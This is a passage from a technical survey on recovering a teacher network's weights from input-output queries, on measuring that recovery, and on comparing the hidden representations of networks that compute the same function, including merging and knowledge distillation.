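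Next, they pool the input-weight vectors of all hidden units in all the students and group nearby vectors. If the activation allows sign flips, they first give all vectors the same sign convention, and if it allows rescaling, they compare only directions. They keep a group if its size is at least a set fraction of the number of students, N, and its vectors point in similar directions. For example, 20 students with 16 units each give 320 vectors. If the teacher has four units and every student matches it perfectly, there are four groups with at least 20 members each. With a minimum group size of 16, the algorithm can still find a teacher unit that four students missed.

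Each remaining group becomes one hidden unit. Its input weights come from the student with the lowest loss. Its output weight is the sum of that student's output weights within the group, because the output weights of duplicate units add up to the teacher unit's output weight.

Networks with ReLU, GELU or softplus activations need a further repair, because a recovered unit may point in the opposite direction from the teacher's. As in the earlier examples of reversed ReLU units, this leaves an affine remainder (a linear function plus a constant), which the researchers find by linear regression and add to the network. In a small ReLU example, flipping the reversed units back removed the remainder and recovered the teacher exactly. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the whole network on the queries.

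In deeper networks, the upper layers of a student match the teacher's only at losses too low to reach in practice. Martinelli and colleagues therefore recover one hidden layer at a time, starting with the first. They freeze the recovered layer's weights, train new students for the remaining layers on its outputs, and repeat. If these new students learn different biases for a recovered unit, the algorithm treats that unit as a bad cluster and removes it.

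### Results on synthetic teachers

Martinelli and colleagues built 150 difficult teachers with 2, 4 or 8 hidden units and 2 to 32 inputs. The input weights were −1, 0 or 1 before rescaling, and the biases came from five evenly spaced values. Many units therefore switch on along parallel lines, and the output looks like a checkerboard. The activation was g(z) = softplus(z) + sigmoid(4z), where sigmoid is the logistic function, and g has no sign or scaling symmetry. They trained each student on 30,000 inputs.

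For one teacher with four units and four inputs, none of 20 students of the same size reached zero loss. When the students had at least twice as many units as the teacher, the algorithm recovered a four-unit network with zero loss to machine precision. The failure of all 20 same-size students depends on the teacher, since most same-size ReLU students matched the four-unit, four-input teachers used by Sandbrink and colleagues.

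With students four times as wide as the teacher, the algorithm recovered 118 of the 150 teachers (79%). In 111 of these cases it also found the right number of units. The other seven networks had up to four extra units, which are easy to recognise because they cancel out or compute a constant. Recovery failed most often for teachers with many units and few inputs. Their students were still improving slowly when training reached the time limit.

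Wide students take more computation to train, so Martinelli and colleagues also compared the two approaches using the same amount of computation. For a teacher with four units and 16 inputs, 2 of 1,024 same-size students succeeded, compared with 72 of 128 students that were eight times as wide.

### Teachers trained on images

The next teachers had one hidden layer and were trained to classify images from MNIST (handwritten digits), FashionMNIST (items of clothing) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). The students were again four times as wide as the teachers. The table shows some of the results. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between a recovered weight vector and the teacher's, so it is 0 when the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles.

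| Images | Activation | Teacher units | Recovered units | Average cosine distance |
|--|--|--|--|--|
| MNIST | g | 256 | 258 | 0.0002 |
| MNIST | tanh | 128 | 133 | 0.0001 |
| MNIST | ReLU | 64 | 72 | 0.0005 |
| FashionMNIST | tanh | 64 | 71 | 0.00005 |
| FashionMNIST | softplus | 64 | 82 | 0.0015 |
| CIFAR-10 | g | 64 | 64 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | softplus | 64 | 68 | 0.014 |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 64 | 123 | 0.0024 |

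A distance of 0.0002 corresponds to an angle of about 1 degree, and 0.014 to nearly 10 degrees. The ReLU network for CIFAR-10 most clearly fails to match the teacher's size. It has almost twice as many units, although those that correspond to the teacher's units are close to them.

The average distance can be small even when one unit is not recovered. For the softplus teacher trained on MNIST, the appendix gives an average distance of 0.0108 and a largest distance of 0.682, which is an angle of about 71 degrees. That one unit accounts for nearly all of the average over 64 units, and the other 63 have an average distance of 0.0001 to 0.0002.

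Martinelli and colleagues recovered a 64-unit MNIST teacher about equally well when they queried it with FashionMNIST images instead of the images it was trained on. They also recovered a teacher with three hidden layers of 30 units each, using 50 students three times as wide. The reconstruction had four extra units in the last hidden layer, and its loss was a thousand times lower than that of similar-sized networks trained from random starts. Standard pruning methods, which remove weights or units from a large network, could not reach both a low loss and the teacher's size.

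### A low loss with the wrong weights

In *Data Augmentation Techniques to Reverse-Engineer Neural Network Weights from Input-Output Queries*, Beiser, Martinelli and colleagues (2025) applied the same algorithm to an MNIST teacher with 512 hidden units and the activation g. With the 60,000 training images as queries, the students reached a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁴, but their error on FashionMNIST images was about 5. The algorithm found only about 82 units, and the average cosine distance to the teacher's units was 0.715, or an angle of 73 degrees.

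Data augmentation creates more queries by altering existing inputs. Most of the usual alterations didn't help enough. The table shows results for the 512-unit teacher. All rows after the first use 180,000 queries.

| Queries | Size relative to teacher | Average distance | Largest distance |
|--|--|--|--|
| MNIST images only | 0.16 | 0.715 | 0.90 |
| with random rotations | 1.04 | 0.018 | 0.87 |
| with horizontal and vertical flips | 1.02 | 0.020 | 0.87 |
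| with noise from −1 to 1 | 0.41 | 0.504 | 0.89 |
| grids of image patches | 1.08 | 0.005 | 0.58 |
| with biased noise up to 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.358 | 0.88 |
| with biased noise up to 1 | 1.00 | 0.00000003 | 0.0000003 |
| with biased noise up to 2 | 1.00 | 0.015 | 0.87 |
| grids with biased noise up to 1 | 1.00 | 0.00001 | 0.0002 |

Biased noise makes two new copies of every image. One copy adds a separate random amount between 0 and 1 to each pixel, and the other subtracts one. The grids combine nine patches from different images into one new image. Only biased noise of the right size, with or without the grids, recovered every unit.

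Beiser and colleagues explain the difference by how much the queries vary a teacher unit's weighted input, w·x + b. If it hardly changes, the queries give the students little information about how the unit's activation curves, and if it changes too much, most queries land where the activation is almost straight. For a unit whose 784 weights form a vector of length one, independent noise from −1 to 1 typically shifts w·x by about 0.58, since most of the changes cancel. Noise from 0 to 1 raises all pixels together, which shifts w·x by half the sum of the weights on average. That is 14 if the weights are all equal, but if their signs are random, the shift is typically no larger than with noise from −1 to 1. The method therefore relies on the teacher's weights having a sum far from zero. Beiser and colleagues measured a larger variation for their teacher, but other teachers might need other queries.

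They then tried a harder task, in which both the teachers and the queries had only 5,000 MNIST images. Without augmentation, the algorithm recovered teachers with up to 32 hidden units. Biased noise raised this limit to 256, and grids with biased noise raised it to 512. The 512-unit teacher has 407,050 parameters, about 81 per image. A teacher with 1,024 units needed more memory than their machines had. All these results come from MNIST teachers with one hidden layer and one activation function.

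### Why the training loss was misleading

Beiser and colleagues attribute the failure to the small number of queries. With 5,000 images and ten outputs per image, the students see 50,000 output values. A 32-unit teacher has 25,450 parameters, but a 64-unit teacher has 50,890, so its outputs on these images can't determine them all, which is consistent with where recovery stopped. On the full dataset, however, the students saw 600,000 values, more than the 512-unit teacher's 407,050 parameters, and recovery still failed. Similar images probably supply much of the same information. The students also had 1.6 million parameters, so they could match the teacher's outputs on the images without recovering its weights.

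The theorems that extend agreement on a sample to agreement on every input require many queries. One is the sample-size theorem for random perfect fits. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves another for analytic networks, which include those with activation g. For almost any choice of 2q + 1 inputs, two such networks with q parameters that agree exactly on those inputs agree on every input. The 512-unit architecture would need 814,101 queries to meet this condition. Biased noise succeeded with 180,000, so the theorem's number is sufficient but not necessary. No such number exists for ReLU networks. Three ReLU units can form a small bump between any two neighbouring queries on a line and output zero at every query, so two different networks can agree on all the queries.

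A second reason is that the students fit the queries only approximately, whereas these guarantees require an exact fit. Weights can be far off even when the output error is small, and students tend to learn teacher units with small output weights last. The students of a 256-unit teacher, which the algorithm did recover, reached a loss of about 10⁻⁶, a hundred times lower than in the failed case. Beiser and colleagues call the two losses comparable and conclude that training loss is a poor predictor of recovery, but the looser fit may have contributed to the failure.

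A third reason is that some pixels never vary. The corners of MNIST images are almost always black, so the weights on those pixels keep their random starting values, as in the earlier example of an input that is always zero. Martinelli and colleagues used a statistical test to remove these uninformative pixels before clustering. Beiser and colleagues do not discuss the problem, and it can't be the whole explanation for their failure, because the algorithm recovered the smaller teachers from images with the same black corners. Biased noise removes the problem because it changes every pixel.

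### Choosing the queries

Another way to get informative queries is to find inputs on which several students disagree. Goldfeder, Roets and colleagues (2024), in *Sequencing the Neurome*, did this with students of the same size as the teacher. For a teacher with 784 inputs, 128 hidden units and ten outputs, the largest error in any parameter was 0.00004 after 550,000 such queries. It was 1.06 with the 60,000 training images, 1.35 with 260,000 real images, and more than 3 with 550,000 random inputs. They also recovered networks with 1.6 million parameters and networks with five hidden layers.

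Martinelli and colleagues had concluded that same-size students usually can't recover a teacher. In both papers, same-size students failed when the queries were ordinary images, so the choice of queries seems to explain much of the difference between the papers' results. Goldfeder and colleagues also had easier conditions in some respects. They knew the teacher's architecture, assumed that it had started from standard random weights, and used leaky ReLU because ordinary ReLU units died too often. Their method succeeded in at least two thirds of the runs for each network they report, but it often failed on narrow deep networks and networks with a narrow middle layer.

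The parameters of a ReLU teacher can also be recovered without a student, using the folds and bends described earlier. In *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks*, Rolnick and Körding (2019) query the teacher along random lines through the input space to locate points where its output changes slope. Further queries around each point show the direction of the fold there. The folds that stay straight far away from the point give the weights and biases of the first-layer units, up to scale and sign. Rolnick and Körding then follow the other folds to the places where they bend. The size of each bend gives the weight between a first-layer and a second-layer unit, and comparing several regions determines the missing signs. In experiments with random networks and small trained ones, the method very accurately recovered the first layer of networks with up to four layers. It also recovered most of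 the second layer in two-layer networks, except for some weights between units whose folds never cross. The method involves no training that could get stuck, but it fails when the teacher's outputs are noisy.

Recovering a network from its outputs would also help someone copy or attack a model that a company offers only as a service, but Martinelli and colleagues considered the networks in such experiments too small for this to be a concern yet.

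Later work proves that queries can recover the weights of other kinds of network. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overparameterization*, point out that Rolnick and Körding did not prove their whole procedure efficient. Their own algorithm provably recovers every weight of certain deep networks in polynomial time. In these networks, the activation is z⁴ or a higher even power, no layer is wider than the one before it, and all weights after the first layer are non-negative. They exclude z² because of the rotation ambiguity described earlier. Two other papers study attention, the operation that transformers use to combine the parts of an input. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) gives a recovery algorithm for a single attention head and shows that the parameters of several heads together are not identifiable in general. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with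 Queries* (2026) nonetheless gives an exact algorithm for a model with several heads, each described by one weight matrix and one output vector.

### How to measure recovery

Comparing a student's weights with the teacher's starts with matching their units. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, treat this as an assignment problem. They score the similarity of every pair of units, one from each network, and find the one-to-one matching with the highest total score. Standard algorithms do this quickly for a single layer, but matching all layers at once by their weights is much harder, so they improve one layer at a time while holding the others fixed. The scores can come from the units' weights or from their activations on a set of inputs. Weights are better for checking parameter recovery, because two units that differ only in their weight on a pixel that is always zero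 have identical activations.

Student units should be matched to teacher units one-to-one, so that a student unit halfway between two teacher units can't count as a match for both. Duplicate student units should be merged before the matching. If a student splits a teacher unit of output weight 1 into two copies of 0.5, matching without merging would pair the teacher unit with one copy, which has the right direction but half the output weight, and leave the other copy unmatched.

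After matching, it is best to report three results separately. The first is size: how many units the recovered network has and what any extra units do. A correct size is weak evidence of recovery by itself. With biased noise up to 0.5, the recovered network had as many units as the teacher, but the average cosine distance was 0.358.

The second is alignment, where the worst match matters as much as the average. The rotated images gave an average distance of 0.018 but a largest distance of 0.87. With 512 units, missing about ten completely and recovering the rest exactly would give the same average. Counting the teacher units without a close match shows whether this has happened.

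Cosine distance also ignores the length of the weight vector. This is harmless for ReLU, where the output weight can compensate, but tanh(x) and tanh(10x) have a cosine distance of 0 and compute very different features. Biases and output weights therefore need their own comparison. For ReLU, both networks should use the same scale convention, such as input weights of length one, before their errors are averaged, because the choice of scale otherwise changes the result. Suppose every weight of a unit with 784 inputs and ten outputs has the same error. Dividing the input weights by 10 and multiplying the output weights by 10 in both networks cuts the average absolute error to less than a quarter, although the student is no better.

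Joshi, Saulus and colleagues (2026), in *Who Guards the Guardians?*, found that every common score for whether a network has recovered known factors fails in some ordinary situation. One score pairs the network's units with factors and averages the correlations. Random units score around √(2 ln m / n), where m is the number of units and n the number of inputs. For 2,048 units, that is 0.12 with 1,000 inputs and 0.39 with 100. If the true factors are correlated, as the units of an image network usually are, the score can reach 0.97 for a network that mixes them all. Another score measures how well a linear regression predicts the factors from the units, so it can't distinguish a student that has recovered individual factors from one that has recovered only combinations of them.

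The third result is the out-of-distribution error, preferably as a share of the variance of the teacher's outputs on the same inputs, because the raw error is hard to interpret without a scale. The test inputs should vary whatever the queries held constant, such as the corner pixels, and preferably include more than one kind of input. A large error rules out a close match in the parameters, as it did for the 512-unit teacher in the FashionMNIST test. If the average alignment is good but this error is large, the likely cause is a missed unit or wrong biases. If the error is small but the alignment is poor, the student may compute the same function with different weights, for example with reversed ReLU units, or the test inputs may be too similar to the queries.

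## Comparisons of the internal features of networks that compute the same function

The recovery experiments compared students with teachers unit by unit. Neuroscientists and many machine-learning researchers instead compare whole hidden layers by checking which inputs produce similar activity in each. A student can match its teacher's output on every input and look completely different by this measure, though researchers often take a close match as a sign that two networks, or a network and a brain, do the same computation.

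### Similarity between hidden responses

The hidden response to an input is the list of the hidden units' outputs, before the output weights multiply them. The representational similarity matrix has one entry for each pair of inputs, the dot product of their hidden responses.

Take the ReLU teacher f(x) = σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) and the inputs P = (1, 0), Q = (0, 1) and R = (1, 1). The hidden responses are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so the entry for P and Q is 0 and the other two pairs have entries of 1. Each of the following changes leaves the network's output the same on every input:

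- Scaling: multiply the first unit's input weights by 3 and its output weight by 1/3.
- Duplication: replace the first unit with two copies, each with an output weight of 0.5.
- Addition: add the idle unit σ(−3x₁ − 3x₂ + 6), with an output weight of zero.

| Network | P and Q | P and R | Q and R |
|--|--|--|--|
| Original | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| First unit scaled | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| First unit duplicated | 0 | 2 | 1 |
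| Idle unit added | 9 | 1 | 1 |

Researchers usually compare two matrices by the correlation between their entries for pairs of different inputs. The correlation between the original network's matrix and that of the network with the idle unit is −1. P and Q, the least similar pair in the original network, are the most similar pair in the network with the idle unit.

Reordering the hidden units or flipping their signs doesn't change the dot product between the layer's responses to two inputs, because each unit adds the product of its responses to them. So a tanh student with the same size and function as an irreducible teacher also has the same similarity matrix. A ReLU student can have a different matrix even after it has recovered the teacher's parameters, because recovery allows the units to be rescaled.

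### Essential and auxiliary parts

Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) proved in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that scaling, duplication and addition are enough to describe how every redundancy in the catalogue for one-hidden-layer networks affects the hidden responses. For example, a cancelling group is an addition followed by duplications.

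The similarity matrix is a sum with one term per unit. For ReLU networks, this sum has an essential part, from units whose folds are visible in the function, and an auxiliary part, from all other units, such as idle units, cancelling groups and constant units. Each visible fold needs at least one unit, which may be active on either side of the fold, and rescaling a unit can give its term any positive weight. The function therefore determines which folds contribute to the essential part, but not how much each contributes, and it does not limit the size of the auxiliary part.

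With tanh, the weights of the teacher's features can change only through duplication, so they are whole numbers.

### Networks that solve XOR

Theiss and colleagues trained 1,000 networks, each with two ReLU units and an output bias, on the XOR task. It has four inputs, with label 0 if the two coordinates have the same sign and label 1 if they have opposite signs. Of these networks, 296 reached a loss below 10⁻¹². They fell into six types, with between 25 and 88 networks each, and the types form two families. In one family, the output depends only on u = (x₂ − x₁)/√2, and in the other only on v = (x₁ + x₂)/√2. One simplified network from each family is

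Network U: 2σ(u) − σ(u + √2) + 1/√2

Network V: σ(v + √2) − 2σ(v) − 1/√2

Both networks output 1/√2 on the inputs with label 1 and −1/√2 on those with label 0, but their outputs differ on other inputs. The four labeled inputs are A = (−1, −1), B = (1, −1), C = (−1, 1) and D = (1, 1). The last row of the table is for U with an added idle unit, which is a copy of V's first unit with its input weights and bias tripled and its output weight set to zero.

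| Network | A, B | A, C | A, D | B, C | B, D | C, D |
|--|--|--|--|--|--|--|
| U | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| V | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| U with the idle unit | 0 | 4 | 2 | 18 | 36 | 40 |

The similarity matrices of U and V have a correlation of −0.03. The enlarged U computes exactly the same function as U, but its matrix has a correlation of only 0.08 with U's and 0.99 with that of V, which computes a different function. Theiss and colleagues call this a double dissociation, since networks with the same function can have almost unrelated similarity matrices and networks with different functions can have nearly identical ones.

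Networks can have very different internal features even without idle units if their functions agree only near the data. The mirror image of U, which replaces u with −u, gives the same output as U everywhere in the square between −1 and 1, but the correlation between their matrices on the four training inputs is −0.66.

### More width, more ambiguity

A wider student can contain more duplicate and auxiliary units. Theiss and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks that compute a fixed function, the range of possible correlations with any reference matrix grows strictly with width until it reaches a limit. The limit depends on the activation, the test inputs and the reference matrix, but not on the function.

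The range extends to −1 and 1 for every reference matrix if the test inputs are affinely independent, meaning that no input is a weighted sum of the others with weights, positive or negative, that add up to 1. For a network with 784 input units, up to 785 test images can satisfy this condition. For n test inputs, the student needs at most n(n − 1)/2 − 1 more units than the smallest network that computes the same function, or 189 more for 20 images.

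When the test inputs don't meet this condition, some matrices can be impossible to produce. For example, if the inputs are −1, 0 and 1 on a line, a ReLU unit that is active at both ends is also active in the middle, where its output is the average of its outputs at the ends. So in any ReLU network, the similarity between −1 and 1 can never exceed the average of their similarities to 0. Testing a layer on many closely related inputs therefore restricts the possible matrices more than testing it on a few unrelated ones.

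Theiss and colleagues use their result to question a popular explanation of why separately trained networks often have similar hidden layers, namely that harder tasks have fewer solutions and so force the networks to be alike. They point out that if networks grow along with their tasks, the number of ways to implement a solution need not shrink. Their proofs show which matrices are possible, but not how often training produces an extreme one.

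### Choosing the smallest weights

One way to remove the ambiguity is to choose, among all networks with the same function, the one with the smallest weights. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied this approach in linear networks with one hidden layer, which compute W₂W₁x, where W₁ and W₂ are the input and output weight matrices. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ leaves the function unchanged for any invertible matrix Q. In one example, they chose weights that arranged the hidden responses in the shape of an elephant while the network still solved its task. When they required the sum of all squared weights to be as small as possible, the hidden responses could differ only by rotations and reflections, which do not change the similarity matrix.

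For ReLU, the argument starts with a single unit. Let ‖w‖ be the length of its input weights and bias taken together, and a its output weight. Its cost is

‖w‖² + a² ≥ 2‖w‖|a|,

with equality when ‖w‖ = |a|. Rescaling changes the left side but not the right side, so the cheapest version of a unit is balanced, with input and output weights of equal size. Idle units only add cost, so they shrink to zero. Units on the same fold with output weights of opposite signs partly cancel, which wastes weight. The minimum cost is therefore

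2 × (the sum of |β| over the visible folds),

where β is the total of ‖w‖a over the units on a fold. In the resulting similarity matrix, each fold has weight |β|, so the folds that bend the function most contribute most.

The original network σ(x₁) + σ(x₂) has the smallest possible sum of squared weights, which is 4. The sum is 11.1 for the scaled version and 58 for the version with the idle unit. It is 4.5 for the version with two copies, but balancing each copy's input and output weights brings it down to 4, and the copies together then contribute the same amount to the similarity matrix as the single unit. Minimizing the sum therefore determines the similarity matrix but not the number of units.

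What remains is the side on which each fold's units are active. Theiss and colleagues proved that the matrix is unique if two conditions hold:

- Some network of the student's width reaches the minimum cost. This is always true if the student is at least as wide as a teacher with one unit per fold.
- The vectors aw, one per fold and with the bias included in w, are linearly independent.

All six XOR solutions meet both conditions. A single-output teacher with d inputs can meet the second condition only if it has at most d + 1 folds, because each vector has d + 1 entries. A teacher with ten random units and 100 inputs meets it, but one with eight units and two inputs can't. The condition is sufficient but not necessary for the matrix to be unique.

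Theiss and colleagues also give an example in which it isn't unique. The tent function, which rises from 0 at x = −1 to 1 at x = 0 and falls back to 0 at x = 1, has two representations of equal cost:

σ(x + 1) − 2σ(x) + σ(x − 1)

σ(1 − x) − 2σ(−x) + σ(−x − 1)

On the input 2, all three units of the first network are active and their contributions cancel, while all three units of the second are off. Students with three to five units have exactly these two minimum-norm matrices, but students with six or more can mix the two versions in any proportion.

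The uniqueness result covers ReLU and other activations that allow rescaling. For tanh, the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights can depend on the student's width. A tanh unit with ‖w‖ = 1 and output weight a = 3 has a sum of squared weights of 10. Replacing it with three copies that each have an output weight of 1 reduces the sum to 6 and triples the unit's contribution to the similarity matrix.

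### Whether training finds the smallest weights

Ordinary training does not generally find the smallest weights. The XOR networks were trained without a weight penalty, on a loss that keeps falling as the weights grow, so there was no minimum to reach. Training with other losses need not find the smallest weights either. Very small gradient steps keep a² − ‖w‖² constant, as in the single-unit experiments, so a ReLU unit that starts unbalanced stays unbalanced. A unit whose output weight is zero passes no gradient to its input weights, so they can keep their random starting values. In lazy training, nearly the whole similarity matrix comes from the starting weights.

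Very small starting weights make the units nearly balanced. Weight decay, which penalises the sum of squared weights during training, has a stronger effect because it shrinks both the imbalance and the idle units towards zero. But a penalised student usually doesn't match the teacher exactly, because making its outputs slightly too small reduces the penalty. Training can also get stuck before it reaches the best solution. A weak penalty and long training can bring the student close to the smallest weights, but the theorems don't guarantee it.

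Braun and colleagues found that robustness to noise in its weights can also lead a network to have a task-specific hidden layer. Noise in the output weights has a larger effect when the hidden responses are large, and noise in the input weights has a larger effect when the output weights are large. Robust networks must therefore keep both the hidden responses and the output weights small, which greatly restricts the hidden responses. Low generalisation error and robustness to noisy inputs don't restrict them in this way, because they depend only on the function the network computes.

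A researcher can also apply the rule after training, without changing the network's outputs, by merging duplicate units, deleting idle and cancelling ones, and balancing the rest. If a ReLU student matches its teacher exactly and satisfies the independence condition, applying the rule to both networks would make their similarity matrices equal.

### What a classifier's probabilities determine

Many classifiers compute a final hidden vector f(x) and give each label y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where g(y) is a learned vector for that label. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two such networks give the same probabilities, their functions f are related by an invertible linear map.

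Suppose a teacher with f and g and a student with f′ and g′ give the same probabilities on every input. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of labels y and z gives

(g′(y) − g′(z))·f′(x) = (g(y) − g(z))·f(x).

Each pair of labels gives one such equation. If M pairs have linearly independent difference vectors in both the student and the teacher, solving for f′(x) gives f′(x) = Af(x), where the invertible matrix A is the same for every input.

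The difference vectors can span all M dimensions only if there are at least M + 1 labels. A language model that predicts the next word fragment has tens of thousands of labels, so it can meet this condition. A digit classifier with ten labels can meet it only if its last hidden layer has at most nine units, which excludes all the MNIST teachers in the recovery experiments. The condition also excludes idle units, because their entries in every g(y), and so in every difference vector, are zero.

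If the condition holds, a linear regression can predict any quantity equally well from the teacher's final hidden layer and from the student's. Individual units and similarity matrices can still differ, because the linear map A may stretch or mix directions. The theorem applies only to the final hidden layer, not to earlier layers. It also requires the two networks to give equal probabilities, although Roeder and colleagues found in experiments that separately trained networks came closer to a linear match with more data, more capacity and longer training.

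### Merging separately trained networks

Two students can have identical similarity matrices and still store each feature in a different unit. Averaging their weights can then produce a network that computes a different function. If one student has input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the other has them in the opposite order, both units of the averaged network have weights (0.5, 0.5). On the input (1, −1), both students output 1 and the averaged network outputs 0. Matching the units before averaging, as Git Re-Basin does, avoids this.

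In *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026) studied networks designed to make this matching unnecessary. They call neurons identifiable if each feature ends up in the same unit in every training run. To encourage this, one can fix some of each unit's weights at random values shared across runs, so that the units are no longer interchangeable.

Breaking the symmetry in the weights isn't enough to ensure that the same unit computes a given feature in every training run. If the inputs vary in only a few directions, units with different fixed weights can still compute the same functions on the data. For example, a unit that can't use one pixel may recover that pixel's brightness from correlated pixels. Bürgin and colleagues therefore measure how much weight a unit needs to compute a given feature. Training tends to produce small weights, so a feature goes to the same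 unit each time only if computing it in another unit would require much more weight.

Their experiments support this account. On MNIST, networks with large fixed weights merged well without matching, but when the fixed weights were zero, merging failed about as badly as it did for standard networks. In a test with 64 hidden units and artificial data, even networks with large fixed weights merged poorly when the data varied in few dimensions. Averaging two networks reduced their training accuracy by 46.4 percentage points for data with two dimensions, 15.7 for eight and 6.1 for 32. Each figure comes from only two pairs of networks.

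But large fixed weights also keep each unit close to its random starting feature, which limits feature learning. Bürgin and colleagues proved that networks that stay this close can't approximate certain targets well.

### Picking out the informative units

A wide student that has learned its teacher contains many near-duplicate units. *Coarse-Graining Hidden Representations* (Mele, Castagna and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for finding a small representative set using only the hidden responses, without labels or output weights. The method records the sign of each unit's response and counts how often each pattern of signs occurs. For any subset of units, it then estimates these frequencies from the subset's patterns, dividing the probability evenly among full patterns that the subset can't tell apart. The best subset is the one that loses the least information in this reconstruction.

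The method was tested on students of erf teachers with 100 inputs. When the student's units were exact copies of the teacher's, the method chose one copy of each, keeping 2 of 10 units for a two-unit teacher and 5 of 25 for a five-unit teacher. For trained students, the smallest subsets that equally represented all teacher units had 4 and 15 units, respectively.

The trained units were very close to the teacher's, with an average angle of about 2.3 degrees. But if two copies of the same teacher unit are each off by that much in unrelated directions, their signs will differ on about 1.8% of inputs by the angle formula for sign units, or roughly 540 of 30,000 examples. The method treats these differences as information worth keeping. Mele and colleagues interpret the extra units as a measure of how far the student is from exact copies. The number of units chosen is therefore not a reliable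 estimate of the teacher's size.

In a classifier that separated the digits 1 and 7, subsets of units chosen this way were still more accurate than random subsets of the same size, especially when few units remained.

### Claims that a matching function supports

For networks with one hidden layer, the evidence needed depends on the claim:

| Claim about the student's hidden layer | What it requires |
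|--|--|
| It contains every unit of an irreducible tanh teacher, or every fold of a ReLU teacher with distinct folds | The same function on every input |
| A linear regression can read the same information from it as from the teacher's | For classifiers, the same probabilities on every input and enough labels |
| Its units correspond one-to-one to the teacher's | Parameter recovery |
| It has the same similarity matrix as a tanh teacher | Parameter recovery |
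| It has the same similarity matrix as a ReLU teacher | A rule that fixes the scale of each unit, even after parameter recovery; for wider students, the smallest weights and the independence condition |
| Each feature is in the same numbered unit in every training run | An architecture that makes swapping units costly on the data |

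## Evidence from distillation and from networks trained on real data

In practice, networks learn from structured inputs such as photographs and text, with labels that come from the world or from another trained model. A network may therefore be unable to express the target exactly, and if the labels come from the world, there are no true parameters to recover. Some findings from planted teachers still hold in these settings, but matching a teacher closely is harder and less clearly desirable.

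### Inputs with hidden structure

Each MNIST image consists of 784 numbers, but the handwritten digits vary in only about 14 independent ways. The CIFAR-10 photographs, with 3,072 numbers each, vary in about 35. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (Goldt, Mézard and colleagues, 2020) builds this property into a teacher-student problem called the hidden manifold model. The model makes each input by drawing D hidden coordinates from a standard normal distribution, mixing them linearly into N numbers, and applying a nonlinear function such as the sign to each number. The teacher computes the label from the D coordinates, while the student receives only the N numbers.

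A teacher unit then has D input weights and a student unit has N, so the student can't recover the teacher's parameters. We can still compare the weighted input of a student unit with that of a teacher unit on the same example, and their correlation takes the place of the overlap. Goldt and colleagues found that these weighted inputs are jointly normal when N and D are large, which let them derive equations for the course of training similar to those for unstructured inputs.

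Student units still specialise when the inputs are structured. In a run with 10,000 input dimensions, 100 hidden coordinates and two units in each network, the correlations between student and teacher units all stayed similar until about ten examples per input dimension. Each student unit then aligned with one teacher unit, as the equations predicted. In wider students, several units aligned with the same teacher unit, though the extra width reduced the error less than it does with unstructured inputs.

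The final error is no longer zero, because the student can't recover the hidden coordinates exactly. With the sign function, about 64% of the variance of each input is linear in the coordinates, and the rest acts like noise. The student therefore has N noisy readings of D coordinates. Even the best student weights leave about 0.6% of the variance of a teacher unit's weighted input unexplained when D/N is 0.01, and about 6% when it is 0.1, so the final error rises with the dimension of the manifold. It hardly depends on the learning rate, whereas with unstructured inputs and noisy labels the error is proportional to the learning rate.

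Real images come with no teacher whose units can be compared with the student's, so the evidence for specialisation on them is indirect. Goldt and colleagues trained students with one, two, four and eight hidden units to separate odd digits from even ones. Every student's error first fell to roughly that of the one-unit student and stayed there for a while, and then the larger students improved further. The same happened with students of a ten-unit teacher in the hidden manifold model and with networks trained on FashionMNIST and CIFAR-10. Specialisation produces error curves of this shape, but other kinds of learning could too.

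When many networks train on CIFAR-10 for a single pass through the data, nearly all of them get certain images right and certain others wrong. Goldt and colleagues found such easy and hard examples in the hidden manifold model but not in a standard teacher-student problem with random inputs. The teachers in both had twice as many units as the students, so an unrealisable target is not enough to produce them.

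### Students that don't match their teachers

Knowledge distillation is closer to the planted setting, because the labels come from a network whose weights we know. If the student has the same architecture, the task is realisable. *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* (Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues, 2021) tested whether students match their teachers in this case, mainly by measuring agreement, the share of test images for which the two networks choose the same label.

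Distillation worked in an easy case, where the teacher was LeNet-5, a small image network, trained on 200 digits to a test accuracy of about 85%. A student with the same architecture, trained on the teacher's outputs for several hundred thousand images, agreed with the teacher on more than 99% of test images.

In a harder setting, with ResNet-56, a much deeper network, as both teacher and student on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, agreement between student and teacher stayed below 80% even with many synthetic images added to the training data. More data raised agreement but lowered the student's accuracy. With little data, the student was more accurate than its teacher, which is possible only because it didn't match the teacher. When the teacher was an average of three networks, and so more accurate than a single one, higher agreement came with slightly higher accuracy.

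Agreement is also hard to interpret, since two accurate networks agree on many images simply because both are right. To test for this, Stanton and colleagues trained students on an unrelated teacher. These students often agreed with the original teacher nearly as much as its own students did.

They traced the failure mainly to training, since the students didn't match their teachers even on the images they trained on. With a smaller network, ResNet-20, agreement on the training data was 79% after 300 passes and only 83% after 5,000. Because the teacher's final weights were a known perfect solution, they could start the student closer to it by mixing those weights with random ones. The student ended at a poor solution when the teacher's share was 25% or less, but reached nearly 100% agreement when it was 37.5%. The optimiser could therefore reach the perfect solution from nearby, but not from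 a random start. Students that end at a spurious minimum when learning from a planted teacher fail in a similar way.

Starting the student from the teacher's *initial* weights did not improve test agreement, which was 77.1%, compared with 77.2% from unrelated random weights. The hidden layers were slightly more similar, however.

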